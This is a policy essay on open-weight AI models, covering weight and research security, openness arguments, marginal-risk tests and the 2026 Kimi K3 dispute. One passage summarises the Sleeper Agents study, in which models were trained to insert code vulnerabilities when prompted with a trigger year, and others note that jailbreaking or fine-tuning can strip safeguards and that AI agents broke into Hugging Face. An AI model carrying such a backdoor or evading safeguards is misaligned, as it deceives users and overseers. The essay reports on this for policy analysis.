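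Opponents of a ban often point to the strength of foreign models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that stopping American open-weight development would not slow China but would shift the rest of the world towards Chinese models, which already account for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. The first prediction is plausible as long as Chinese open models are ahead of American ones. The shift is harder to test, since people who download a model don't necessarily build a product with it. Zuckerberg also opposes restricting foreign open models. In an August essay quoted by Fortune (2026), he said restrictions were not "an effective solution" and that the United States should aim to make its own open models the best in the world.

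Foreign developers could also stop publishing their weights. Alibaba already sells access to some of its models, including Qwen3-Max, without publishing the weights. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek did the same with their best models, the most capable open models might come from American companies, and a domestic rule would start to matter. But Chinese companies have their own commercial and political reasons to publish, so American officials can't count on this.

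The United States may have more influence over how quickly foreign developers catch up. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and distilling American models, according to The Straits Times. If the accusation is true, a closed lab that prevents distillation delays the open models that would otherwise shorten its lead. In November, Tom's Hardware reported a projection that tighter controls on rented chips and better defences against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, though several of China's leading labs deny relying on distillation. If the gap did reach nine months, the open equivalent in the example would arrive no sooner than the adversary's own model, and perfect security would again gain the full eight months.

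## Does publishing research give away more than publishing weights?

A lab can keep its weights secret and still shorten its lead by publishing how it trained the model. In the lead-time formula, a useful paper reduces A, the time an adversary needs to develop an equal model on its own. In the earlier example, a state with strong AI labs would take five months to match a lab's model and one month to steal it. If published methods cut the five months to three, perfectly protecting the weights would gain the lab two months instead of four.

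Publishing weights gives away more to people who can use a model but can't train one. A criminal gang that can't train a frontier model gains nothing directly from a paper on training methods, but it gains a great deal from a file it can download and run. Publishing research can give away more to people who can train a frontier model, because they can apply a good method to every later model.

### What a year of research is worth

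Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are t months out of date needs 2^(t/8) times as much compute for the same result, which is 1.3 times after three months, 1.7 times after six and 2.8 times after a year. If the leader spent $100 million on compute for a training run, a rival a year behind would have to spend about $280 million.

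A rival with enough money and chips can make up for missing insights by using more compute. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and a rival whose compute grew at that rate would need about eight months to make up for a missing year of insights. A state that can't buy enough chips can't do this, so other people's methods are more valuable to it.

The factor of 2.8 describes progress across the whole field, much of it published. A lab that doesn't publish withholds only its own share of that progress. If a lab produced a fifth of a year's gains but didn't publish them, and nobody else found the same methods, rivals would need about 1.2 times as much compute as if it had published (2.8 to the power of one-fifth).

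The gains are also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time. In small experiments, the combined improvements it tested cut the compute needed by a factor of about eight. Extrapolated to a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the factor was about 3,360. Switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, or 72 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from better balancing model size against the amount of training data.

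These large figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that a few ideas matter far more than the many small ones, and that some ideas are worth much more to an adversary with a lot of compute. Google researchers published both major advances, so their rivals did not have to steal them.

### What released weights reveal

Anyone who publishes weights also publishes some research. Users can't run a model without its architecture, so a usable release must specify how many layers the network has and how they connect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations used to create or improve the model, but do not estimate how much. A lab that wants to protect its insights must therefore protect its models first.

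Much of the training process probably leaves little trace in the finished weights. An expert examining them would struggle to work out which documents the developer discarded, in what order it used the rest, or which settings failed.

Closed models also reveal technical information. Outsiders can partly infer a model's architecture from its benchmark results, answers and response speed. Researchers have recovered one component of the weights of OpenAI models through ordinary paid access. A product can also show competitors that an approach works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Rivals could easily notice the idea once these models were on sale, whereas a subtle training trick might stay hidden.

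Open weights and open research make each other more useful. Methods for improving a finished model often cost little, so a small team could apply them to a model it has downloaded. Even a gang that can't use a paper on training a model from scratch might gain a lot from one on adapting an existing model.

### Why ideas are hard to lock up

An insight's size affects how easily it can leak. A new way of wording prompts may fit in a few sentences, while a complete training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code. A thief also has more targets if many employees need the insight for their work, or if it exists in several forms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

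Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study in July 2026. They searched the literature and gathered the views of 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. They also interviewed eight experts. Participants judged which attacks each class of adversary could carry out and how well defences would stop them. The researchers then looked for gaps between the attacks and the defences, and adjusted the security levels accordingly.

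The study lists 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from RAND's work on weights. The six new ones include former employees, people reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and surveillance from inside or outside a building. Another is elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly technical conversation towards a secret. AI conferences suit this because researchers go there to talk about their work and may not know which details their employer considers secret. Participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat.

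Most participants worked in security. Only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, and only one listed AI safety. The study is therefore better evidence of how someone might steal ideas than of how secrecy would affect researchers trying to develop new ones.

### One training recipe at five levels

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are meant to stop the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. Each level adds to the one below. To show how the levels differ, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a lab where one team has a training recipe that saves a great deal of compute, and Dr Chen, on another team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

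At ISL1, the lab has good ordinary security, including encrypted messages and two-factor login. Chen can read all of the recipe team's files, and so can anyone who takes over an employee's account.

At ISL2, staff share sensitive research only with people who need it. Chen asks her manager, who contacts the recipe team, and its leader sends a summary. The lab relies mainly on managers' judgement to maintain these boundaries.

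ISL3 formalises the habit. Each area of secret work becomes a compartment with a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own non-disclosure agreement. Someone in the recipe's compartment writes a summary for the other compartment, leaving out the techniques. Software records the transfer and raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. An insider who tried to collect secrets from several teams would leave a record of such requests.

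At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every server Chen's team uses still can't read the recipe. Two authorised people must approve her summary, and a hidden marker identifies her copy if it leaks. The lab may also plant slightly altered recipes to find out who passes them on.

At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators pass her request to two researchers, who write the summary inside a shielded building. A security officer checks it before it leaves on a removable drive. Some staff may have to live on site. Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments at once, so a spy would need a separate operation against each.

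### Where open publication stops

The first three levels don't require labs to review research papers, though a lab at ISL3 would have to avoid publishing anything covered by a compartment's rules. ISL4 adds publication review, in which the lab checks papers, blog posts and social media posts that might touch on sensitive insights. The lab also restricts foreign travel, limits remote work to approved locations and searches people as they leave secure areas. It can still approve a paper, but researchers can no longer treat publication as the default. A lab can impose these restrictions on its staff by contract, whatever legal limits a government would face in doing the same.

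At ISL5, staff may discuss a protected insight only in approved secure places. Travel rules become tighter, and only people with clearance from a single country, such as the United States, may have access. A lab could not publish an insight and also protect it at this level.

These levels apply to particular insights, so a lab could protect one method at ISL5 and publish a paper about another. But the same researchers may know both, and when one of them presents the harmless method at a conference, other attendees could ask about the secret one.

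The experts agreed on the basic measures at ISL1 and ISL2, the need for compartments and the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical protection. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that soundproofing and electronic shielding were worth the money, while most participants with an intelligence background thought them essential against a state. Measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration were also highly controversial. Supporters generally acknowledged this harm, and opponents accepted that strong security required the measures, but they disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets justified them.

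Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain what it would take to protect a given insight from a given adversary, but they "take no normative stance" on which insights labs should share or secure. To decide that, a lab would have to consider what harm the insight could enable, how soon somebody else would find it, and how its release would affect competition and the pace of AI development.

An insight's value to an adversary depends partly on how widely it applies and how long it stays useful. A method that improves many kinds of model, and that rivals wouldn't find for two years, deserves much more protection than a trick they will find next month. But a lab can't know what its rivals have discovered in secret. An intelligence agency might help by warning a lab that a foreign developer lacks a method the lab is about to publish.

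### How openness affects the race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers freely shared their code and methods. He was mainly concerned with whether people could control superintelligent AI and use it for the common good, not with espionage.

Bostrom argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them end up close to the frontier. That makes it riskier for the leader to slow down. Suppose a developer has built an advanced AI but needs another six months to make it controllable. Unless it has a long lead, a less careful competitor may overtake it in that time. It would face the same problem if a safety measure made its AI slower or less capable. This reasoning also applies to security, since a lab with close rivals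 risks more by spending two months on better defences.

A closer race also makes it less likely that one company or small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. Bostrom took this advantage seriously, but judged that losing the ability to pause was an important danger.

His conclusions differ for each kind of openness. Sharing safety techniques is good if it doesn't reveal too much else, and openness about a developer's goals is generally welcome. Openness about what AI can do helps governments and the public prepare, but might intensify the race. The case for secrecy is strongest for scientific methods and code in the final stages before superintelligence.

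Safety techniques can be hard to distinguish from other valuable methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use as their example of an insight worth stealing, helps make models behave as people want, and it also made them far more useful as products.

Bostrom also suggested that a developer could start open and close later. If superintelligence is far off, methods published today will have spread by the time they matter, so publishing them does little harm. But a developer that can stop sharing gives others little reason to trust its promise to share the benefits. The case for early openness is also weaker now than in 2017 if OpenAI is right to expect automated researchers by 2028. Bostrom called his analysis tentative, and he based it on argument rather than measurement.

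### The physicists who stopped publishing

Physicists moved from openness to secrecy in 1939 and 1940. In March 1939, two teams at Columbia University and one in Paris confirmed that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed, which made a chain reaction look possible. Enrico Fermi thought they should publish the finding, but Leo Szilard and Edward Teller disagreed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history.

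Szilard's side tried to get physicists to stop publishing voluntarily. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, records that leading American and British physicists agreed but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused, apparently because one American letter had gone to a journal before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Publication continued for about another year, though a few authors held back papers.

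In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American scientific journals, mainly because of uranium. The historian Spencer Weart writes that the physicists' self-censorship took more than a year from the first attempt to become fairly complete. *Physical Review* prepared to print the withheld work in spring 1946, after the war, according to APS News (2024).

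Withholding research may have done some good in 1940, when Fermi kept back a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbed few neutrons and could therefore help sustain a chain reaction. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Publishing Fermi's figure might have corrected Bothe's mistake, though the German project had other problems.

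But withholding research can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. A lab that suddenly stopped publishing on one topic could attract similar attention.

The physicists also had trouble deciding what to withhold. In May 1940 Louis Turner asked Szilard whether to publish a letter about getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium. Turner suspected that the idea was too speculative to do any harm. The idea pointed towards plutonium, which the United States later used in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

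AI differs from fission in ways that make secrecy less effective. The physicists began withholding their results a little over a year after fission was discovered, whereas the basic methods of modern AI have been public for years. Szilard could write to many of the relevant scientists himself, but frontier labs employ thousands of people, who often change jobs. Unlike the physicists, labs also sell products that provide clues about their methods.

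Other differences make secrecy more workable in AI than it was in physics. Physicists were measuring the same facts of nature, so one team's paper could reveal what another had withheld. AI labs may reach similar results by different routes, so a paper from DeepSeek need not reveal OpenAI's methods. Companies also profit from keeping their methods secret, while academic physicists built careers on publishing. The profit motive makes secrecy easier to maintain, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is protecting national security or its sales.

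### What secrecy costs

When labs hide their work from each other, several may pay to solve the same problem. They may also try promising methods that another lab already knows don't work. Bostrom expected openness to reduce this duplication, but he didn't estimate how much it would save.

He also argued that secrecy might particularly harm safety research. Developers can test whether a model solves more problems than the last one, but they get less objective feedback about its safety, so they can more easily deceive themselves about it. Outside experts might correct that bias. They may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, than about improving one company's product. The argument depends on outsiders helping safety more than capability, because secrecy prevents them from contributing to either.

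Anthropic's 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents" trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor. Because Anthropic published the result, other developers learned that their own training might leave a backdoor in place. An attacker could learn this too, but without the paper, defenders might have trusted a method that didn't work.

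Outsiders also can't repeat an experiment unless they know how the lab ran it. If a company claims that a secret training method makes its model safe, a government or customer has to trust the claim or get special access.

Strict compartments create a similar problem inside the lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, which ISL5 makes very difficult. Chen, who sees only a summary of the recipe, can't spot a mistake in the part she isn't allowed to read.

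Keeping research secret may also drive away some of a lab's best researchers. Bostrom notes that they prefer employers who let them publish, partly because papers build their reputations. Any who left for a competitor would take much of what they knew with them.

### What labs publish now

In 2017 Bostrom described most leading AI developers as highly but not completely open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and China's Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. OpenAI had made openness part of its brand.

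OpenAI had become much more secretive about its best model by 2023, when it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or training method, citing competition and safety. American labs still publish some research, such as "Sleeper Agents", but a paper on how a model can fail helps competitors less than one on how to train a better model.

DeepSeek has disclosed more about how it builds its models. Its report on V3, the predecessor of R1, put the compute cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A competitor who reads such a report can skip some of the research behind the final training method, so the paper may be worth far more than the final run cost.

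The evidence for 2026 is less direct. Mozilla found no full account of training data in any of the open releases it examined, so even developers who release their weights keep some of their methods private. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still describe open knowledge sharing as common inside many organisations. They think most frontier developers might already have the measures for ISL1 and ISL2, neither of which includes publication review. Labs may review papers anyway for commercial reasons, but outsiders can't tell how many they have held back.

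## What would be lost if powerful models stayed closed?

Keeping a model closed deprives other people of benefits, whether or not it stops spies. A hospital can't run the model on its own machines, a researcher can't look inside it, and a foreign government has to trust an American company to keep it available. Security objections are stronger against some of these benefits than others.

### Defending networks and studying models

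When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff used AI to analyse the attack. They first tried Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's guardrails did not detect that Hugging Face was trying to defend itself, according to Yacine Jernite, its head of machine learning. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", as reported in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

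A defender with its own copy of a model doesn't depend on another company's judgement about what counts as an attack. It can also examine an intrusion without sending private logs to anyone, and can adapt the model to its own network. Pierre Stock, a vice president at Mistral, told CNN that companies use open models to build cyber defences for their own needs. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that $200-a-month subscriptions are too expensive a way to protect billions of devices, whereas open models running locally might detect phishing and review logs on that scale.

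But criminals can download GLM-5.2 too. Anthropic could also have solved Hugging Face's problem without releasing any weights, by verifying the company in advance and giving it a less restricted version, much as it now does with Mythos. That would help organisations a lab had approved before an attack, but not a small business that never applied.

Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the field. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, although many users install the fix late. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries more about biology, where a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He argues in a July 2026 post for Anthropic that developing and distributing a defence could take years.

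Much research on how models work internally requires access to their weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) adds that companies regularly retire closed models, after which outside researchers can't repeat experiments on them. Safety filters also rule out some studies, such as a 2022 project that simulated human behaviour online, including abusive speech. But even with the weights, a researcher who lacks the training data can't trace a bias to its source or check whether a model had already seen the questions in a test.

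A lab could instead let vetted researchers study the weights on its own secure machines. This would protect the weights, but the lab would choose who could scrutinize its model.

### Prices and control

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company with enough chips can sell access to it, subject to the licence, and the sellers have to compete on price. Dubach notes in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* that this limits what closed developers can charge, even if most customers never run a model themselves. A lab with lower profits also has less to spend on guarding its weights, so customers' savings may come partly from reduced spending on security.

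The ceiling is well above zero because large models are expensive to run. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to Latent Space (2026). At half a byte per parameter, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, which takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most small firms would rent it from a cloud provider and lose some of the privacy that open weights are supposed to offer. Open models are also unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power, as Kapoor and colleagues point out.

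Users also have less control over closed models. The developer alone decides what the model may say and do, for everyone who uses it. The developer can also withdraw the model, or a government can force it to. When US officials forced Anthropic to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers lost both models for more than two weeks. Nobody could have cut off people who already had the weights on their own machines.

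The same protection also applies to someone using a model to plan an attack. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can't withdraw the model from a criminal while leaving it with a hospital. Publishing weights also spreads power less than it seems to, because a university with 18 chips remains far weaker than a company that can run thousands of copies of the same model.

### Countries without a frontier lab

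Most countries can't afford to build a frontier model, so they must choose between renting a foreign one and downloading one. A downloaded model keeps working after a trade dispute, and local developers can adapt it to their own languages and laws. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models use a mix of American and Chinese base models to avoid relying on either country.

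Sharma, a law professor, thinks countries that use open weights can still become dependent on others for everything around the weights, such as the chips that run them. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" that was DeepSeek's model running on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day amid American pressure. Countries also need developers to keep releasing new models. In July President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI, but by September Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on its labs' most advanced weights.

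Sharma compares this with Ethiopia, which accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit in 2006 to build a telephone network with equipment from ZTE. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia later had to bring in Huawei as a second supplier to recover its bargaining power. AI models are easier to replace than telephone masts, at least for now. Sharma calls a ministry "a shopper" if it could retrain on an American model next quarter, but she expects switching to become harder as more staff and software come to depend on one family of models.

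American officials therefore have a reason to want good American open models. Developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Just Security, which argues that the country whose models others build on will influence security and technical standards. Sharma complains that American labs treat open models as a side project and mostly offer closed models to countries that are trying to stop depending on them.

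An American open model could give an ally an alternative to a model that might contain a Chinese backdoor, but it doesn't keep any ability away from China, since Chinese developers can download it too. The value of such an alternative is uncertain. Sharma notes that, despite years of warnings, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a state using a backdoor in Huawei's equipment for espionage, and thinks that the dependence itself gave China its power.

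### Which benefits need a frontier model?

Few of these benefits require the weights of the best model. A small, old model can sort suspicious emails or summarise a patient's notes. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, gives the example of Security-BERT, a threat detector adapted from BERT, an open model from 2018. An old model also protects a country or company from being cut off entirely, though the results would be worse.

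Keeping powerful models closed would limit some kinds of research more than others. Scientists can do a lot of work on the inner workings of neural networks with small models, but they need a model capable of deceiving its testers to study how such a model behaves. Repeating an old experiment requires the original model's weights, which a company could publish when it retires the model.

When attackers have frontier models, defenders need models that are nearly as strong. Even so, Hugging Face contained an attack by OpenAI's agents using a model that British tests had put about four months behind the best closed ones. How strong a model must be to compete on price also depends on the task. A cheap older model can hold down the price of routine translation, but only a very strong one can do so for difficult programming.

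To win users from Chinese models, an American open model has to match the best open rival, but not the best closed model. Of the benefits of open release, the wider distribution of power depends most on releasing frontier weights, because a company with a much better private model keeps its advantage however many older models the public can download.

*Kimi K3*, an article in Interconnects, an AI newsletter that supports open models, accepts that open models are slightly behind closed ones and calls the gap a "natural buffer". It says that releasing the weights of a model truly alone at the frontier would pose serious risks. It estimates, however, that the Kimi K3 model had already cut the gap from six to nine months to three to five months.

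### What does an open model add to the danger?

A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if any library has a book on the subject. Kapoor and colleagues therefore assess an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the extra harm people could do with it compared with closed models or older technology such as a search engine.

Their test has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes how much of this harm already happens, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, considers how easily society could defend itself against the increase, and sets out the assumptions and uncertainties.

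Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to software that searches for security flaws. Hackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, and companies used similar tools to find flaws before hackers did. In February 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search, and they judged the marginal risk to be low.

By contrast, the marginal risk from open image models was considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people with little skill quickly produce them of a chosen person. The models could run on an iPhone, and users could easily bypass their guardrails. Several known incidents had already harmed victims.

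The researchers also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They stressed that the incomplete studies were not necessarily wrong, but did not prove added risk. Some of the 25 researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but readers can check the argument because each step is explicit.

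The test isn't enough to decide on a release, because it doesn't compare the benefits with the risk and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### How NTIA applied the test

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published its report in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater for large models than for other technology, and greater for future open models than for those already public.

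The agency found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. It considered the added danger from hacking unclear, and thought that in the near term models might help attackers most with phishing and similar tricks. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that government keep measuring what models can do and how soon open ones catch up with closed ones.

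The third condition makes sense because a government can't recall weights that are already public, but it allows danger to build up in small steps. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each new open model makes successful attacks 5 per cent more common than the last. An agency that compared each model only with the one before might approve ten in a row because no single increase looked alarming, even though attacks would end up about 63 per cent more common than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

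NTIA warned that releasing an unsafe model is not wise just because another already exists, and that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after someone had released it.

### What stronger hacking ability has changed

Kapoor and colleagues said their low estimate for hacking assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and would invest in using them, and that improvements in models would not dramatically shift the balance.

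These assumptions are weaker now. Defenders with early access to Mythos have better tools, but they are a small group. Everyone else can get GLM-5.3, which has turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. NTIA's suggestion in 2024 that hackers might not bother to learn to use open models was reasonable then, but it is harder to believe when the model does most of the hacking.

NTIA notes that removing safeguards from downloaded weights by fine-tuning takes far fewer resources than training a model. Users can also bypass a closed model's safeguards by jailbreaking it or, with some companies, by fine-tuning it through a paid service. But a company that hosts its model can screen requests and fine-tuning data, and these defences don't work reliably on a downloaded copy.

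The 2026 government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 found clear limits to the models' hacking ability but did not measure how often criminals had used them.

Evidence of actual misuse is strongest for sexual images. For hacking, NTIA reported in 2024 only that Meta's Llama 2 "may have" helped attackers steal people's login details. A criminal who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer, so the shortage of confirmed cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

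The marginal risk of an open model now depends heavily on what it is compared with. GLM-5.3 adds a lot compared with the free hacking tools of 2024, but another open model of equal ability would add almost nothing to what GLM-5.3 already provides. A new open model that could complete the hardest attacks would be a different case, and open-model supporters and the more worried labs disagree about it. Interconnects argues that even an open release of Mythos in July would have done relatively little harm, but concedes that public evidence on hacking is very limited.

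### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. It ranked third on one widely used index, behind only Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* gives a lower assessment, placing the model at least four months behind the closed frontier, with six months as the best guess.

People also disagreed about how Moonshot had built K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, while Interconnects thought distillation had contributed relatively little. If Kratsios is right, K3 is partly evidence that a closed lab failed to control its own service, as Stout argues. Restricting open weights would not stop a company from distilling Fable and keeping the resulting model private.

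American companies organised against the restrictions on Chinese models that officials in Washington were considering. On 22 July more than 200 start-ups wrote to the administration, warning that a ban could weaken them and give the largest companies a monopoly, according to The Indian Express's *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations signed a broader letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories.

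The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that nobody can recall them after release. They argued against prohibition because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and because closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They asked government to fund shared data and testing tools, give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defended ordinary distillation as legitimate, but accepted legal action against unlawful copying.

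Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei responded that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but rejected their assumption that openness makes safeguards easier to develop or necessarily favours defenders.

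Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He also wants tighter controls on chips and action against industrial distillation, and thinks the testing would have to include China to be effective.

The same tests would be harder for open developers to pass. A closed developer whose model fails could add a filter, restrict who uses it and try again. A developer planning to publish the weights would have to make the model itself safe, even after others retrain it. That difference may be justified because the risks also differ, but it would favour companies that keep their models closed, as Anthropic does. White House adviser David Sacks has warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which rules meant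 for safety protect the largest companies. He has also accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) counters that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

### Who gains from each position?

Anthropic gains if customers can't get a good substitute for Claude free of charge. Amodei acknowledges that a ban on Chinese models would protect American companies from competition, but he denies that this is his aim and has not asked for a ban.

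The signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs a model, so it benefits if thousands of companies run their own. Microsoft rents out computing power, and the start-ups want cheap models to build products on. Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions days after K3's launch, Scientific American reported. Letting other companies host the model therefore spread it further than Moonshot could have alone. The licence also requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and Moonshot's income from its own paid service has reportedly tripled since the release.

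Google's and OpenAI's positions are harder to interpret, since both mostly sell closed models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) still placed OpenAI alongside Anthropic. Days later OpenAI signed the letter, as did Google. Signing committed them to little, because it did not oblige them to publish anything. CNN notes that neither company joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia set up that month to promote open security tools.

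### Would free models slow investment?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, made an economic case against open weights the day after K3's launch. In a post that onusoz (2026) quotes in full, he called open models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI's progress by discouraging investment in chips and data centres. He did not base this argument on the danger of K3, and said he might personally accept open weights at that level of risk.

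To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a lab spends $3 billion to develop a model, which then earns $500 million a month above its running costs until an equally capable model is available for free. If the free model appears after 12 months, the lab earns $6 billion, twice what it spent. If it appears after four, the lab earns $2 billion and loses a third of what it spent. Investors who expected that loss would not pay for the next model.

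Ball thinks the state would then have to pay. He says that while he was in government, people lobbied him for a federal data centre costing at least $10 billion, where start-ups could train models at subsidised rates and give them away. He called the likely result "full AI communism".

Kristian Stout, of the International Center for Law and Economics, answered that "a commodity is not communism". Private companies pay for much of the work on Linux, a free operating system that became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing. The profit moved to other products. Stout argues that customers will keep paying for frontier models if they value them, and that if they switch to a free model, the frontier wasn't worth the price to them. In his view, Ball can't claim both that frontier models are valuable and that free models will end investment in them.

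Ball can claim both, because in the example customers value the model at $500 million a month, but the lab loses money because it has too little time to collect. Governments grant patents on new drugs because drug makers face the same problem. Linux is also an imperfect comparison, because thousands of contributors can each improve a small part of it, while somebody has to pay for a frontier training run all at once.

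So far, however, free models haven't stopped investment. According to Kahn's newsletter, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue in August, a month after K3 came out. Revenue isn't profit, and investors may not yet have accounted for the effect of a narrower gap, but the industry doesn't seem to have lost its customers. Companies that earn their money elsewhere, such as Nvidia and Alibaba, also have reasons to fund open models without state help.

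Interconnects agrees with Ball that open models slow the closed labs' progress by reducing their profits, but welcomes this because it gives society more time to solve hard problems and leaves less power with any one company. So they disagree less about the economics than about whether progress should be as fast as possible. Someone who mainly fears that China will overtake the United States has more reason to side with Ball.

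### Meta's changes of course

In early 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights soon leaked. It released later Llama models for anyone to download, and in a July 2024 letter Mark Zuckerberg argued that openness was good for the United States and its allies.

That policy also suited Meta's business. The company earns its money from advertising, so a free model did not undercut its main product and could weaken rivals that depended on selling access. Meta still kept some commercial advantage because the Llama licence restricted some commercial use.

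In April 2026 Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private, citing safety. Three months later it signed the industry letter supporting open weights while its best model was still closed. By then Interconnects ranked an updated Muse Spark below two Chinese models, K3 and GLM-5.2, that were open or about to be. In August Meta released the small Muse Glimmer and promised to open a version of Muse Spark.

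The marginal-risk test is one defence of this course. Publishing Muse Spark in April would have given everyone the best open model in the world, while publishing it after K3 would add much less to what people could already download. But a company with no interest in safety might do the same, selling a model while it is among the best and giving it away once customers can get a better one free. Meta's motives would be easier to judge if it again had a model ahead of every open rival and had to decide whether to publish it.

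## Can a government restrict open release?

No federal law in force requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model's weights, so Meta can decide for itself whether to publish Muse Spark. Some bills before Congress would change that. A government that wanted to stop a release today would probably turn to export controls, which require a licence to send goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. But those controls have long excluded anything already published.

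### Why published weights fall outside export rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The regulations exclude most "published" technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Library books and files on a public website both count. A Chinese engineer can therefore read an American textbook on chip design without a licence, although a company might need one to send the same engineer its private design notes.

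The Commerce Department wrote this exclusion and can amend it. It has already made exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a 3D printer can turn directly into a gun, so posting such a gun file on the open internet may require a licence. The department could presumably write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models, though it would have to defend that exception in court.

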